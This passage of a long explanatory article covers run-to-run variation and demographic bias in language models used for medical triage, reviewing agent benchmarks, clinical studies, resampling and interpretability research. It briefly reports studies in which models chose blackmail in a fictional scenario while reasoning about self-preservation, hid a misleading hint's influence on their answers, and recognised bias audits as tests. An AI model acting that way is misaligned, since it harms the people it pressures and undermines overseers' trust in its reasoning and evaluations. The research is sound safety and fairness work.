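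They also argue that rounding matters at temperatures above zero, since it changes the probabilities from which the software draws. It does, but the random draw causes far more of the variation between runs. Two runs will disagree about half the time whether "urgent" has a probability of 0.5 or 0.525.

### Sensitivity to wording, format and faults

Changing the wording of a request can change the answer even without random sampling. Different words produce different activations and scores, so a model at temperature zero might always answer "urgent" to one version of a message and "soon" to another. A hospital that tests only whether the model gives the same answer to identical messages would miss this difference.

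Rabanser and colleagues tested agents for both kinds of variation, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files. They also attempted 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's airline customer service simulation, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The researchers excluded the rest because others had found mistakes in them.

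Each agent did each task five times. The temperature was zero where the model allowed it, but reasoning models ran at their default settings, so some of their variation may come from random sampling. For each task the researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases that imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In separate tests they changed the format of dates and database fields, or made the agents' tools fail with errors such as timeouts.

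Their measure of *outcome consistency* is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. At p = 0.9 this is 0.8² = 0.64, and at p = 0.5 it is 0. The formula equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so it compares the variance of the outcomes with the largest variance possible. An agent that fails a task every time scores 1 on it, just like one that always succeeds. This is intentional, because the measure should not depend on accuracy. If an agent always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, its consistency is 1. If it has a 60% chance on every task, its accuracy is the same but its consistency is 0.04.

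With only five runs, the measure makes agents look steadier than they are. An agent with a true p of 0.5 will rarely split its runs evenly, and can't with an odd number like five, so its expected score is 4 × 0.25 / 5 = 0.2 rather than 0. For a true p of 0.9, the expected score is 0.71 rather than 0.64.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. On GAIA, the amount of computation also varied widely between runs of the same task, which makes costs hard to plan.

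The results for paraphrased requests are more mixed. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers think this is because an airline agent has few possible actions, so it often takes the same action even when it slightly misreads the request. On the open web, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different search and go further off course with each step.

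Their measure for wording divides accuracy on the paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals, so it can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, an agent completes only tasks 1 to 60 in the original wording and only tasks 41 to 100 in the new wording. The ratio is a perfect 1, although the outcome changed on 80 tasks.

Tool failures and new data formats did little damage to most models. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that paraphrasing a request causes agents more trouble than technical faults do, but their fault test may have been mild. The test software caused a fault in 20% of calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would therefore have received an error in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

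After each task, the agents also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, although most agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. On GAIA, recent models' ratings do not separate successes from failures noticeably better than earlier models' ratings did, and a company needs ratings that do this if it wants to send doubtful cases to a person.

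Newer models broke the airline's rules much less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Serious violations, such as exposing customers' data, were rare. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

They acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents do, that they tested each benchmark with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and that the language model that judged safety violations may have made mistakes. They also note that other measures were possible, and that operators may get the best accuracy at temperatures above zero, where agents would probably be less consistent than in these tests.

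They also answer two objections. The first is that reliability will follow automatically once models are capable enough. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The second is that consistency isn't always desirable. It isn't desirable for brainstorming, so they advise operators to ignore the measures that don't suit their purpose.

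### Unannounced updates

When a supplier changes a model, earlier test results may no longer apply. The change may improve the model's answers on average but still reverse the answer for some patients. Suppliers may also switch to a cheaper or less precise version to save money, and Fu and colleagues cite research on how customers could detect such a swap by comparing outputs.

Ordinary variation makes an update harder to detect. Suppose the model used to answer "urgent" to a test message in 90% of runs, and today it does so in seven of ten runs. Even if nothing has changed, seven or fewer "urgent" answers will occur about 7% of the time. With a hundred such messages, the hospital should expect about seven of them to show a drop at least this large by chance, so it has to look at all the results before blaming an update. With batch-invariant software at temperature zero, a single changed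 answer would show that the model, the software or the hardware had changed.

The FDA draft recommends that medical device manufacturers report any differences between the version they tested and the one they release, and assess how these could affect safety. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals even if the model stays the same, because the databases and tools an agent uses also change.

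### Repeated questions about the same patient

Clinical studies usually can't separate these causes, but they measure the variation a doctor would see. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, asked six models about four hospital patients. They used the models' public websites at default settings over about two weeks in spring 2025 and asked each question five times in fresh sessions. Random draws, rounding and any updates during that period could all have contributed to the differences between answers.

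Each question had a yes-or-no answer. The researchers chose cases where guidelines give limited direction and doctors are known to disagree. They took each model's most frequent answer as its recommendation. Internal consistency is the share of the five runs that gave this answer.

| Decision | Recommendations of the six models | Lowest consistency | Models that never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuse blood when haemoglobin is just below the usual threshold | 4 yes, 2 no | 0.6 | 2 |
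| Restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer | 3 yes, 3 no | 0.6 | 2 |
| Discharge despite a slightly worse kidney test | 3 yes, 3 no | 0.8 | 4 |
| Give a substitute while a blood thinner is paused for a procedure | 1 yes, 5 no | 0.6 | 4 |

The lowest possible consistency score is 0.6, because with two options and five runs, one option must come up at least three times. A fair coin would score 0.6 in 62.5% of such tests and 0.8 in 31%. Of the 24 combinations of model and patient, 12 were fully consistent, 6 scored 0.8 and 6 scored 0.6. A score of 0.6 from only five runs doesn't prove that a model was equally likely to choose either option, but it means that a second run could easily have reversed the advice.

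Only OpenEvidence, a service trained on medical literature, never changed its recommendation. It also gave the shortest and most definite answers, which Landon and colleagues warn can hide how uncertain a decision is. None of the responses mentioned that the cases had no clear answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against discharging the patient with the kidney result in all five runs, but it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury, so giving the same answer each time did not mean its reasoning was sound. All six models are now old. The patient descriptions were only a few lines long, and more detail might have made the answers more consistent.

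In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave three models 518 medical exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease. They paired each question and case with each of five instructions on how to reason, such as "use analytic reasoning", and ran every combination 100 times at a temperature of 0.5, which produced 912,000 answers. To measure repeatability, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists from different runs. They also measured how widely each model spread its probability over the candidate tokens.

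In general, they found no correlation between repeatability and accuracy. The exception was when models were instructed to reason intuitively from symptoms and test results, in which case correct answers tended to have more concentrated token probabilities. The overall lack of correlation seems to contradict Pinhanez and colleagues, whose models were right more often when they were consistent, and the success of semantic entropy at detecting errors.

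The contradiction is probably smaller than it looks. Pinhanez and colleagues compared only the chosen option, whereas Shyr and colleagues compared whole explanations. Two explanations may use mostly the same words but end with different diagnoses, or reach the same diagnosis in different words. The accuracy check was also limited to ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions, and its marks came from an earlier study in which doctors had reviewed that model's answers. When the instructions changed, the meaning of the answers changed least for the smallest of the three models, which has one billion parameters, and this is a good reason not to choose a medical model by consistency alone.

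Newer models also give inconsistent answers. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on the records of 30 patients who had had cancer surgery at a German hospital. The researchers gave the model the text of three sets of treatment guidelines and asked for a recommendation under each set, once in each of three sessions on different days. All three recommendations agreed in 61 of the 90 combinations of patient and guideline set (68%).

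Recommendations varied more for colorectal cancer than for pancreatic cancer. After surgery for pancreatic cancer, most patients whose cancer hasn't spread should have chemotherapy. For colorectal cancer, the right treatment depends on several test results, and the guidelines sometimes allow either chemotherapy or observation. In some cases, therefore, all the different recommendations may have been acceptable. They would then be unpredictable but not inexact, though a patient could still be told to have chemotherapy on one day and not on the next.

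### Do doctors vary just as much?

Doctors also disagree about such cases, so we should expect some variation from a model that learned from their writing, as Landon and colleagues note about their own results. The cancer study offers the most direct comparison, because a tumour board, a meeting of specialists, had already discussed every patient. The board's advice fully matched the German guidelines in 21 of 30 cases, and the majority answer from the model's three runs did so also in 21.

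The board and the model also tended to depart from the guidelines in the same cases. Both followed them for 17 patients and neither did for 5. Krollmann and colleagues infer that the difficulty often lies in the case rather than in the model. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. If their departures were unrelated, both would still follow the guidelines for about 15 patients on average, and there would be about a 6% chance of both following them for 17 or more.

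The comparison also leaves out how much one doctor's judgements of the same case vary, which is the kind of variation that matters most here. Disagreement between two doctors is like disagreement between two models. Running one model five times is like showing one doctor the same case five times, without the doctor remembering it. None of these three studies did that, and the tumour board judged each patient only once. In its draft, the FDA treats variation within and between clinicians as separate quantities and asks manufacturers to assess both when clinicians' judgements serve as the standard for testing a device.

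Another difference, according to Shyr and colleagues, is that doctors can explain their reasoning and put a disagreement in context. A language model can also produce an explanation on request, but a run that recommends chemotherapy has no access to the run that advised against it. At a tumour board, a specialist who disagrees can argue the case and may change the others' minds. Krollmann and colleagues warn that a two-to-one vote among runs can discard a reasonable minority recommendation without any discussion. A hospital could avoid this by showing the doctor how the runs split as well as the majority answer.

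## Explaining and forecasting variation from inside the model

Suppose the triage model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For one patient it concludes "urgent" in seven runs out of ten and "soon" in the other three. The hospital may want to know where in the text the runs diverge, why, and how often each answer will come up in future runs. Researchers can find where the runs diverge by running the model many times, without looking inside it. Explaining the divergence and forecasting the answers are harder, and the model's activations may help with both.

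### Finding where the runs diverge

By the end of a long answer, the outcome is usually settled. The last token may have a probability near 100% even though a different word near the start would have led to another answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such words by resampling:

1. Generate one answer by always taking the likeliest token.
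2. At each position, list the tokens that had a probability of at least 5%.
3. Append each of these tokens in turn to the text before it, and let the model finish the answer 30 times.
4. Count the final answers, weighting them by the probability of the token they followed.
5. Use a statistical test to find positions where the mix of final answers changes abruptly.

Suppose the triage model has written "The pain sounds", and the next token is "serious" with probability 0.6 or "mild" with probability 0.4. After "serious", 90% of the continuations end in "urgent", and after "mild", 20% do. The chance of "urgent" before this token is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. This token is a fork because it moves that chance to either 0.9 or 0.2.

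The researchers applied the method to GPT-3.5, using 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens and cost about $2. The share of answers with at least one abrupt change was 0% for a simple puzzle about coin flips, 43% for exam questions and 63% for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names. One question required identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34. There the model wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation from then on ended with Mia Sara. Other forks occurred at tokens that look unimportant, such as an opening bracket.

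With only 30 continuations, some apparent changes are noise. If the true chance of an answer is 50%, estimates from 30 runs have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 200 continuations on 100 exam questions, with two open models of 8 billion parameters. This took 1.77 billion tokens. The small fluctuations shrank as the number of samples grew, at the rate expected of sampling noise, leaving long stable stretches separated by a few sharp forks. Pooling the results from neighbouring positions cut the computation to about a quarter without making the method worse at locating forks, although it gave slightly less accurate estimates around the largest ones.

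Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so researchers often resample at each sentence rather than at each token. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they used only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with something different in meaning. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answers most.

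An older test, in which researchers interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer at once, had identified the calculations as important. This is compatible with the resampling result, because a calculation can be necessary for the answer and still be predictable once the model has written its plan. Interrupting shows when the model can first give the answer, while resampling shows when it becomes likely to reach it eventually.

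Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning once may not remove the idea, because the model can write it again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They used a fictional scenario in which four models blackmailed someone. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. A stated reason may therefore have little effect on the outcome. Inserting handwritten sentences also had little effect, but inserting sentences the model had generated in that context had much more. A tester who edits the reasoning by hand could therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning doesn't matter.

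The same method can show what influences a hiring decision. Macar and colleagues chose eight job-application prompts to which the model Qwen3-8B gave varying answers. On average, the model recommended an interview 46% of the time. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among the most common of those that pushed it strongly towards "no".

Some influences bias many small steps in a model's reasoning instead of acting at a single fork. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues added a misleading hint to exam questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 solutions that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence was responsible.

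### What circuit tracing can explain

Most circuit methods use the activations from one pass through the layers to explain why a model gave a particular token a high score. Bogdan and colleagues call this approach too fine-grained for reasoning models. The solutions they studied averaged 4,208 tokens, and each token had its own pass.

Researchers can narrow the search by resampling to find a fork, then tracing only the token there. In one of GPT-3.5's physics answers, the correct acceleration was 8.9 m/s², but the model wrote 9.8. At the fork, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. A circuit might show that the equation in the text raised the score of "8" while the familiar figure for gravity on Earth raised the score of "9". But it couldn't explain why one run continued with "9" and another with "8". The two runs have the same text and activations up to that point, and the sampling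 software supplies the random number that separates them.

Internal signals can also roughly indicate which sentences matter. Bogdan and colleagues found attention components that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These sentences tended to have larger effects in the resampling test, but the correlation was only 0.22. Blocking attention to a sentence, a causal test, gave a correlation of 0.20 with resampling. The researchers consider this correlation substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is itself noisy. With correlations this low, neither signal could replace resampling.

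When server load changes an answer, the cause lies outside the model's weights, which are the same in both runs. Activations can still show which choices were near ties, such as the one between "Queens" and "New York" in the texts about Richard Feynman. The choice between "9" and "8" in the physics example was not a near tie, because their scores differ by ln(0.54/0.29) = 0.62, and a tiny rounding difference would not reverse their order.

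Internal methods are better suited to explaining variation caused by wording. If the model answers "urgent" to one version of a message and "soon" to another at temperature zero, a researcher can patch activations from one run into the other until the answer switches. This shows which tokens and layers produce the different answer. The same approach could help explain why an answer changed after an update, but the researcher would need access to both versions of the model.

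### Forecasting the answers from activations

Resampling takes too much computation to run on every patient's message. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe could predict the result of resampling from the model's activations. The test used Llama 3.2 3B on ten mathematics questions. At each token, the probe's target was the whole distribution of final answers from resampling, not a single label.

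They scored the forecasts by KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero for a perfect forecast:

| Forecast based on | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Llama's own activations | 0.11 |
| Activations of another model, Gemma 2 2B, reading the same text | 0.19 |
| The most common answer every time | 0.85 |
| Equal probabilities for all answers | 1.53 |

With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.11 on a yes/no question is like forecasting 50% when the true chance is 73%, and 0.19 is like forecasting 50% when it is 80%. Gemma's activations can reflect only the text, so most of the improvement over the simple baselines comes from information that any reader of the text would have. The remaining gap may arise because Llama's activations contain something about its own later choices, or because the two models represent the text differently.

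Zur and colleagues held out some tokens for testing, not whole questions. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar outcome distributions, which made the test easier, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained on old messages could forecast the answers to a new patient's message.

The researchers also tried to steer the model towards particular answers. In one problem, a shop sells a book for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the question is what happens if it sells the book for 25.75. The book cost the shop 25, so the correct answer is a 3% profit, but the model wrote that it would "calculate the loss" and answered a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well until the word "loss" and almost never afterwards. Across tokens in this example, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the answer's probability without steering. If this pattern is general, an operator who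 wants to correct a model by steering has to do so before the model settles on an answer.

A probe's successful forecast does not show that the model represents the possible continuations in advance. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the activations may only describe the current situation, and the probe may have learned to infer the continuations from that description. For example, a triage probe might learn that vague messages often get mixed answers, even if the model does not represent those answers beforehand.

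*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* uses the shape of a model's uncertainty as it reasons, including its slope, to predict whether the answer will be correct. Across five models and two reasoning tasks, these predictions reached an AUROC of up to 0.807.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Finding rare failures by sampling takes many runs. If a failure has probability p per run, a tester needs 1/p runs on average to see it once. After 1/p runs, the tester has only about a 63% chance of having seen it, and a 95% chance requires about 3/p runs.

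The same arithmetic limits what a clean test proves. Suppose the triage model makes no dangerous error in 3,000 independent runs. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000. A hospital that handles 200,000 messages a year could still expect up to 200 dangerous errors. The bound is much weaker if the runs aren't independent. If the tester ran 60 messages 50 times each, and the model either always or never fails on a given message, the test amounts to 60 trials, and the upper bound is 4.9%.

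Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for better methods than ordinary sampling. They used models with one, two or four layers at temperature zero, so the probability is the chance that a random input triggers an output, rather than the chance that rerunning the same input does. Each target was a single token with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A method could run the model 65,536 times, which is usually too few for ordinary sampling to find even the most common targets. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion runs, which would produce the rarest tokens only about four times, so the values for those tokens are rough.

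Importance sampling tests suspicious inputs more often than they occur in real use, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 1 in 100,000 real messages, and a tester puts it in 1 in 10 test messages. The phrase is then 10,000 times as common in testing as in real use, so each failure on a message containing it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. If 1,000 test messages produce 50 failures, all on messages with the phrase, the estimated failure rate is 50 / 10,000 / 1,000, or 1 in 200,000.

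The other approach extrapolates from activations. It splits the final activations for each input into two parts, a component along a direction linked to the target token and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. This produces n² artificial cases from n inputs, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which may be false.

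Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into an apparently random 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen number, but someone who knows how the function works can estimate the probability that a random input will produce it as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

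When a search finds no input that triggers a failure, it estimates the failure's probability as zero, which can be dangerous. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses this problem by dividing a rare event into more common steps, much as a chance of 1 in a million is six successive chances of 1 in 10. The method starts from typical activations, keeps those closest to the failure, generates variations of them and repeats. The estimate depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the activations that real inputs cause.

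The best method also depends on which mistakes cost more. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Some scoring rules penalise underestimates more than overestimates. For example, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. Parulekar and Liu found that the older extrapolation method could do better than theirs under this kind of scoring because it tended to overestimate. When they penalised both kinds of mistake about equally, their method was better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about level on the two-layer one. A hospital would probably prefer to overestimate the probability of a fatal error, but too many false alarms would waste its doctors' time.

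### Estimates from a model's structure

A mechanistic estimate would use a model's weights to calculate how often an output occurs, without running the model on sample inputs. It would be most useful for failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this kind of reasoning with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the best guess for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Once the first digit is found to be 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Calculating all 20 digits gives the true sum, 78. They argue that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it could otherwise correct them.

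*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a neural network's average output by starting with the distribution of inputs and approximating how each layer changes it. The method tracks the activations' averages, how they vary together, and how their distribution departs from a bell curve. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage grew as the target output became rarer.

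These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates structure that the calculation would have to take into account, and even very small trained models are difficult. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, includes one with 432 parameters. The centre would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate matched sampling on that model. A language model used for triage has billions of parameters, so for now a hospital has to rely on sampling and on methods that search for failures.

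### Judging an interpretation by its predictions

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that claims about a model's internal workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. On this view, a researcher who claims that a feature represents chest pain should be able to predict which new messages will activate it and how removing it will affect the model's answers. Many existing claims would fail this test. In one case the paper cites, a feature linked to refusals in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

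Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have proposed a stricter standard. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes their conjecture that for anything random sampling can estimate, some method based on the model's structure can do at least as well. This standard could define mechanistic interpretability. It would also make progress easy to measure, because researchers could compare an explanation's forecasts with those of sampling using the same amount of compute.

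One objection is that good forecasts don't require understanding. The probe on Gemma's activations forecast Llama's answers fairly well, although Gemma's activations don't show how Llama works. An interpretation should therefore forecast better than a method that uses the text alone. Lee, Liu and colleagues also note that several features may appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. Forecasting the effects of interventions is a harder test, because two explanations that make the same predictions for ordinary inputs may make different ones for what happens when a researcher removes a component.

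A correct explanation may also fail to predict a single run. If a model outputs "urgent" with probability 0.7, even someone who understood the model completely could predict the next random draw correctly at most 70% of the time. A fair test of the explanation is therefore whether it predicts that probability.

An explanation can also be useful without forecasting anything. Lee, Liu and colleagues describe a model for knee X-rays that identifies medical concepts and then uses them to make its prediction. When experts corrected the concepts, the predictions improved significantly. The experts needed to know which concepts to correct, but not how often the model would be wrong.

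A hospital could apply the predictive test by asking researchers to forecast how often the model will answer "urgent" to each of a hundred new messages, and then running each message many times. It could compare their forecasts with estimates from just five runs per message. When the true share of "urgent" answers is 70%, a five-run estimate has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so an explanation whose forecasts were typically further off than that would be less informative than running the model five times.

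## Attitude bias: unwarranted tilts for or against people and views

To check the triage model for attitude bias, an auditor can change one detail of a message and leave the relevant facts alone. In one version a man with chest pain might write that his wife is worried, and in the other that his husband is. The auditor sends each version many times and compares the results:

gap = P(urgent | same facts, version A) − P(urgent | same facts, version B)

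This is a counterfactual test, because it estimates how the model would have treated the same patient if only that detail had been different. The model has an attitude bias if the gap persists over many runs and cases and the changed detail doesn't justify it. To test for bias about views, an auditor could give a hiring model the same application twice, changing only whether the applicant volunteered for a left-wing or a right-wing party.

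*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) similarly defines harmful bias using the difference between a model's output probabilities and what they would be if the input left out any information that is unacceptable to use. The published formula takes the inverse of this difference, which would give a perfectly fair model an infinite bias, so the difference itself is the better measure.

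### Choosing a baseline and a cue

Some of the changes an auditor finds may only be the model's usual variation between runs. Young and Matthews cite an audit in which changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that six models gave inconsistent answers in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs. The models and tasks differed, but the overlap suggests that a change in 10% or 20% of decisions is not evidence of bias on its own.

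The auditor must also decide how to signal the group, for example with an explicit label, a name or dialect. A label such as "Black patient" is clear, but developers train models to be careful with such labels. A name is less obvious, but it may also suggest age or social class, and with only one name per group, the auditor can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the group. Young and Matthews cite an analysis of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects, so a model that passes a test with names could fail one with dialect.

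Models can also recognise a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave sets of four applications, identical except for the names, to five models. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked all four candidates equal every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal rankings of otherwise identical applications therefore reveal little about how a model treats race.

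### Unequal accuracy and agreement with the user

A model with only a statistical bias can pass the counterfactual test, and so can one that is less accurate for one group. Suppose women with heart attacks mention nausea more often than men do, and the triage model is bad at recognising heart attacks from nausea. It will miss a larger share of heart attacks in women, but changing "woman" to "man" in a message about nausea won't change the answer. The hospital would have to compare error rates for real male and female patients to find this problem.

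In tests of political views, agreement with the user can look like attitude bias. Suppose a model marks two equally good essays out of ten, and the auditor varies both the essay and the apparent politics of the user:

| Essay | Agreeable model: left-wing user | Agreeable model: right-wing user | Tilted model: either user |
|---|---|---|---|
| For higher taxes | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| For lower taxes | 6 | 8 | 6 |

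The agreeable model gives both essays an average of 7, so it has no fixed tilt towards either view. The tilted model gives the first essay the higher mark whoever is asking. An auditor who appeared left-wing in every test would get marks of 8 and 6 from both models, so couldn't tell them apart. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat international conflicts, cites a paper titled *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, which suggests that this confusion affects real audits.

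### When is a difference warranted?

Some inherited diseases, such as sickle cell disease, are far more common in people of some ancestries than others. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 400 people of one ancestry and 1 in 40,000 of another. One patient of each ancestry reports a kind of pain that is 20 times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. This multiplies the odds of disease by 20, so the chance rises to about 4.8% for the first patient and 0.05% for the second. If the hospital orders a blood test whenever the chance is above 1%, it should test only the first patient.

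This difference is warranted because ancestry changes the chance of disease and nothing else in the messages makes ancestry redundant. If both patients have already tested negative on a reliable blood test, their ancestry no longer justifies treating them differently for this disease.

Now suppose two men write that they have twisted an ankle. One mentions his wife and the other his husband, and the model recommends a mental-health assessment only for the second. Calling this a bias requires four premises:

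1. The messages describe the same medical facts, and neither contains any sign of distress.
2. A patient's sexuality doesn't say enough about his need for an assessment to change the decision.
3. The extra referral is not simply a benefit. It may waste the patient's time, offend him or distract from the ankle.
4. The difference recurs across many runs and many cases.

The second premise is the most disputed. If depression is more common among gay men, one could argue that sexuality is relevant in the same way as ancestry. Rejecting all use of group rates would also rule out the blood test, so the reply has to be more specific. Suppose 20% of gay men and 10% of straight men need an assessment, and the hospital refers anyone whose chance is above 15%. The hospital would then also have to refer every other group above 15%, which might include people who have recently lost their jobs. A model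 that applies the rule only to sexuality isn't following the evidence. A nurse can also ask the patient how he has been feeling, and his answer is far more informative than his sexuality.

One could also object to the third premise by arguing that doctors miss many mental-health problems, so extra referrals do good. In that case, the straight patients who don't get a referral lose out instead, and the difference between the groups still needs a justification.

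Another objection is that a patient who mentions his sexuality for no obvious reason may seem to imply that it matters. An auditor can deal with this by stating the patient's sexuality in both versions, instead of comparing a gay patient with one whose sexuality is unknown.

It can be wrong to use even accurate statistics. Resnik's example is someone at a party who guesses that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. The guess may be statistically sound, but many people would find it inappropriate. Which evidence is relevant is therefore partly a moral or legal question.

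Childhood obesity is a difficult case. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots 78 questions three times each, for a total of 1,638 answers. Most questions described two ten-year-olds who differed in one respect, such as race or family income, and asked which had the higher risk of obesity. When both children shared a risk factor, such as too little sleep, the models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions. Six of the seven models chose the Black child over the white child in most of the six areas tested, while ChatGPT rated them equal in all six.

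American health data show higher obesity rates among Black children, and poverty is a well-established risk factor. But the questions stated that "all other conditions are equal". If this covers diet, exercise, sleep and medical care, income has few remaining ways to affect a child's weight, and "equal" is the better answer. If it covers only the facts in the question, the group rates are still relevant. The study is therefore weak evidence of unwarranted bias, although it shows how readily most models use group membership when asked to choose. None of the models used stigmatising language in its ordinary advice, so a reviewer who checked only the wording would have missed this tendency.

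### Medical cases with changed patient backgrounds

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, a study led by Mahmud Omar of Mount Sinai in New York, appeared in Nature Medicine in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients.

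In the most striking result, models recommended mental-health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated, according to Tzortzatou Nanopoulou's *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). The Mount Sinai researchers compared the models' answers with doctors' judgements and with each model's answer to the same case without a label, Healthcare Innovation reports in *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). When a model's answers to the two versions differ, the doctors' judgements help show which is wrong.

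The problem persisted in the next generation of models. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with the same kinds of label. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in 100% of cases, so the recommendation can't have depended on the patient's symptoms. The older GPT-4o recommended screening in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

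*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar but smaller tilt in 136,000 answers from ten models about patients with digestive problems. The odds that a model recommended a mental-health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for patients without a label, and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If models recommended an assessment for 20% of patients without a label, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean they recommended one for 29% of Black homeless patients. A language model wrote the cases and two specialists reviewed them, but the cases may not resemble real patients' records.

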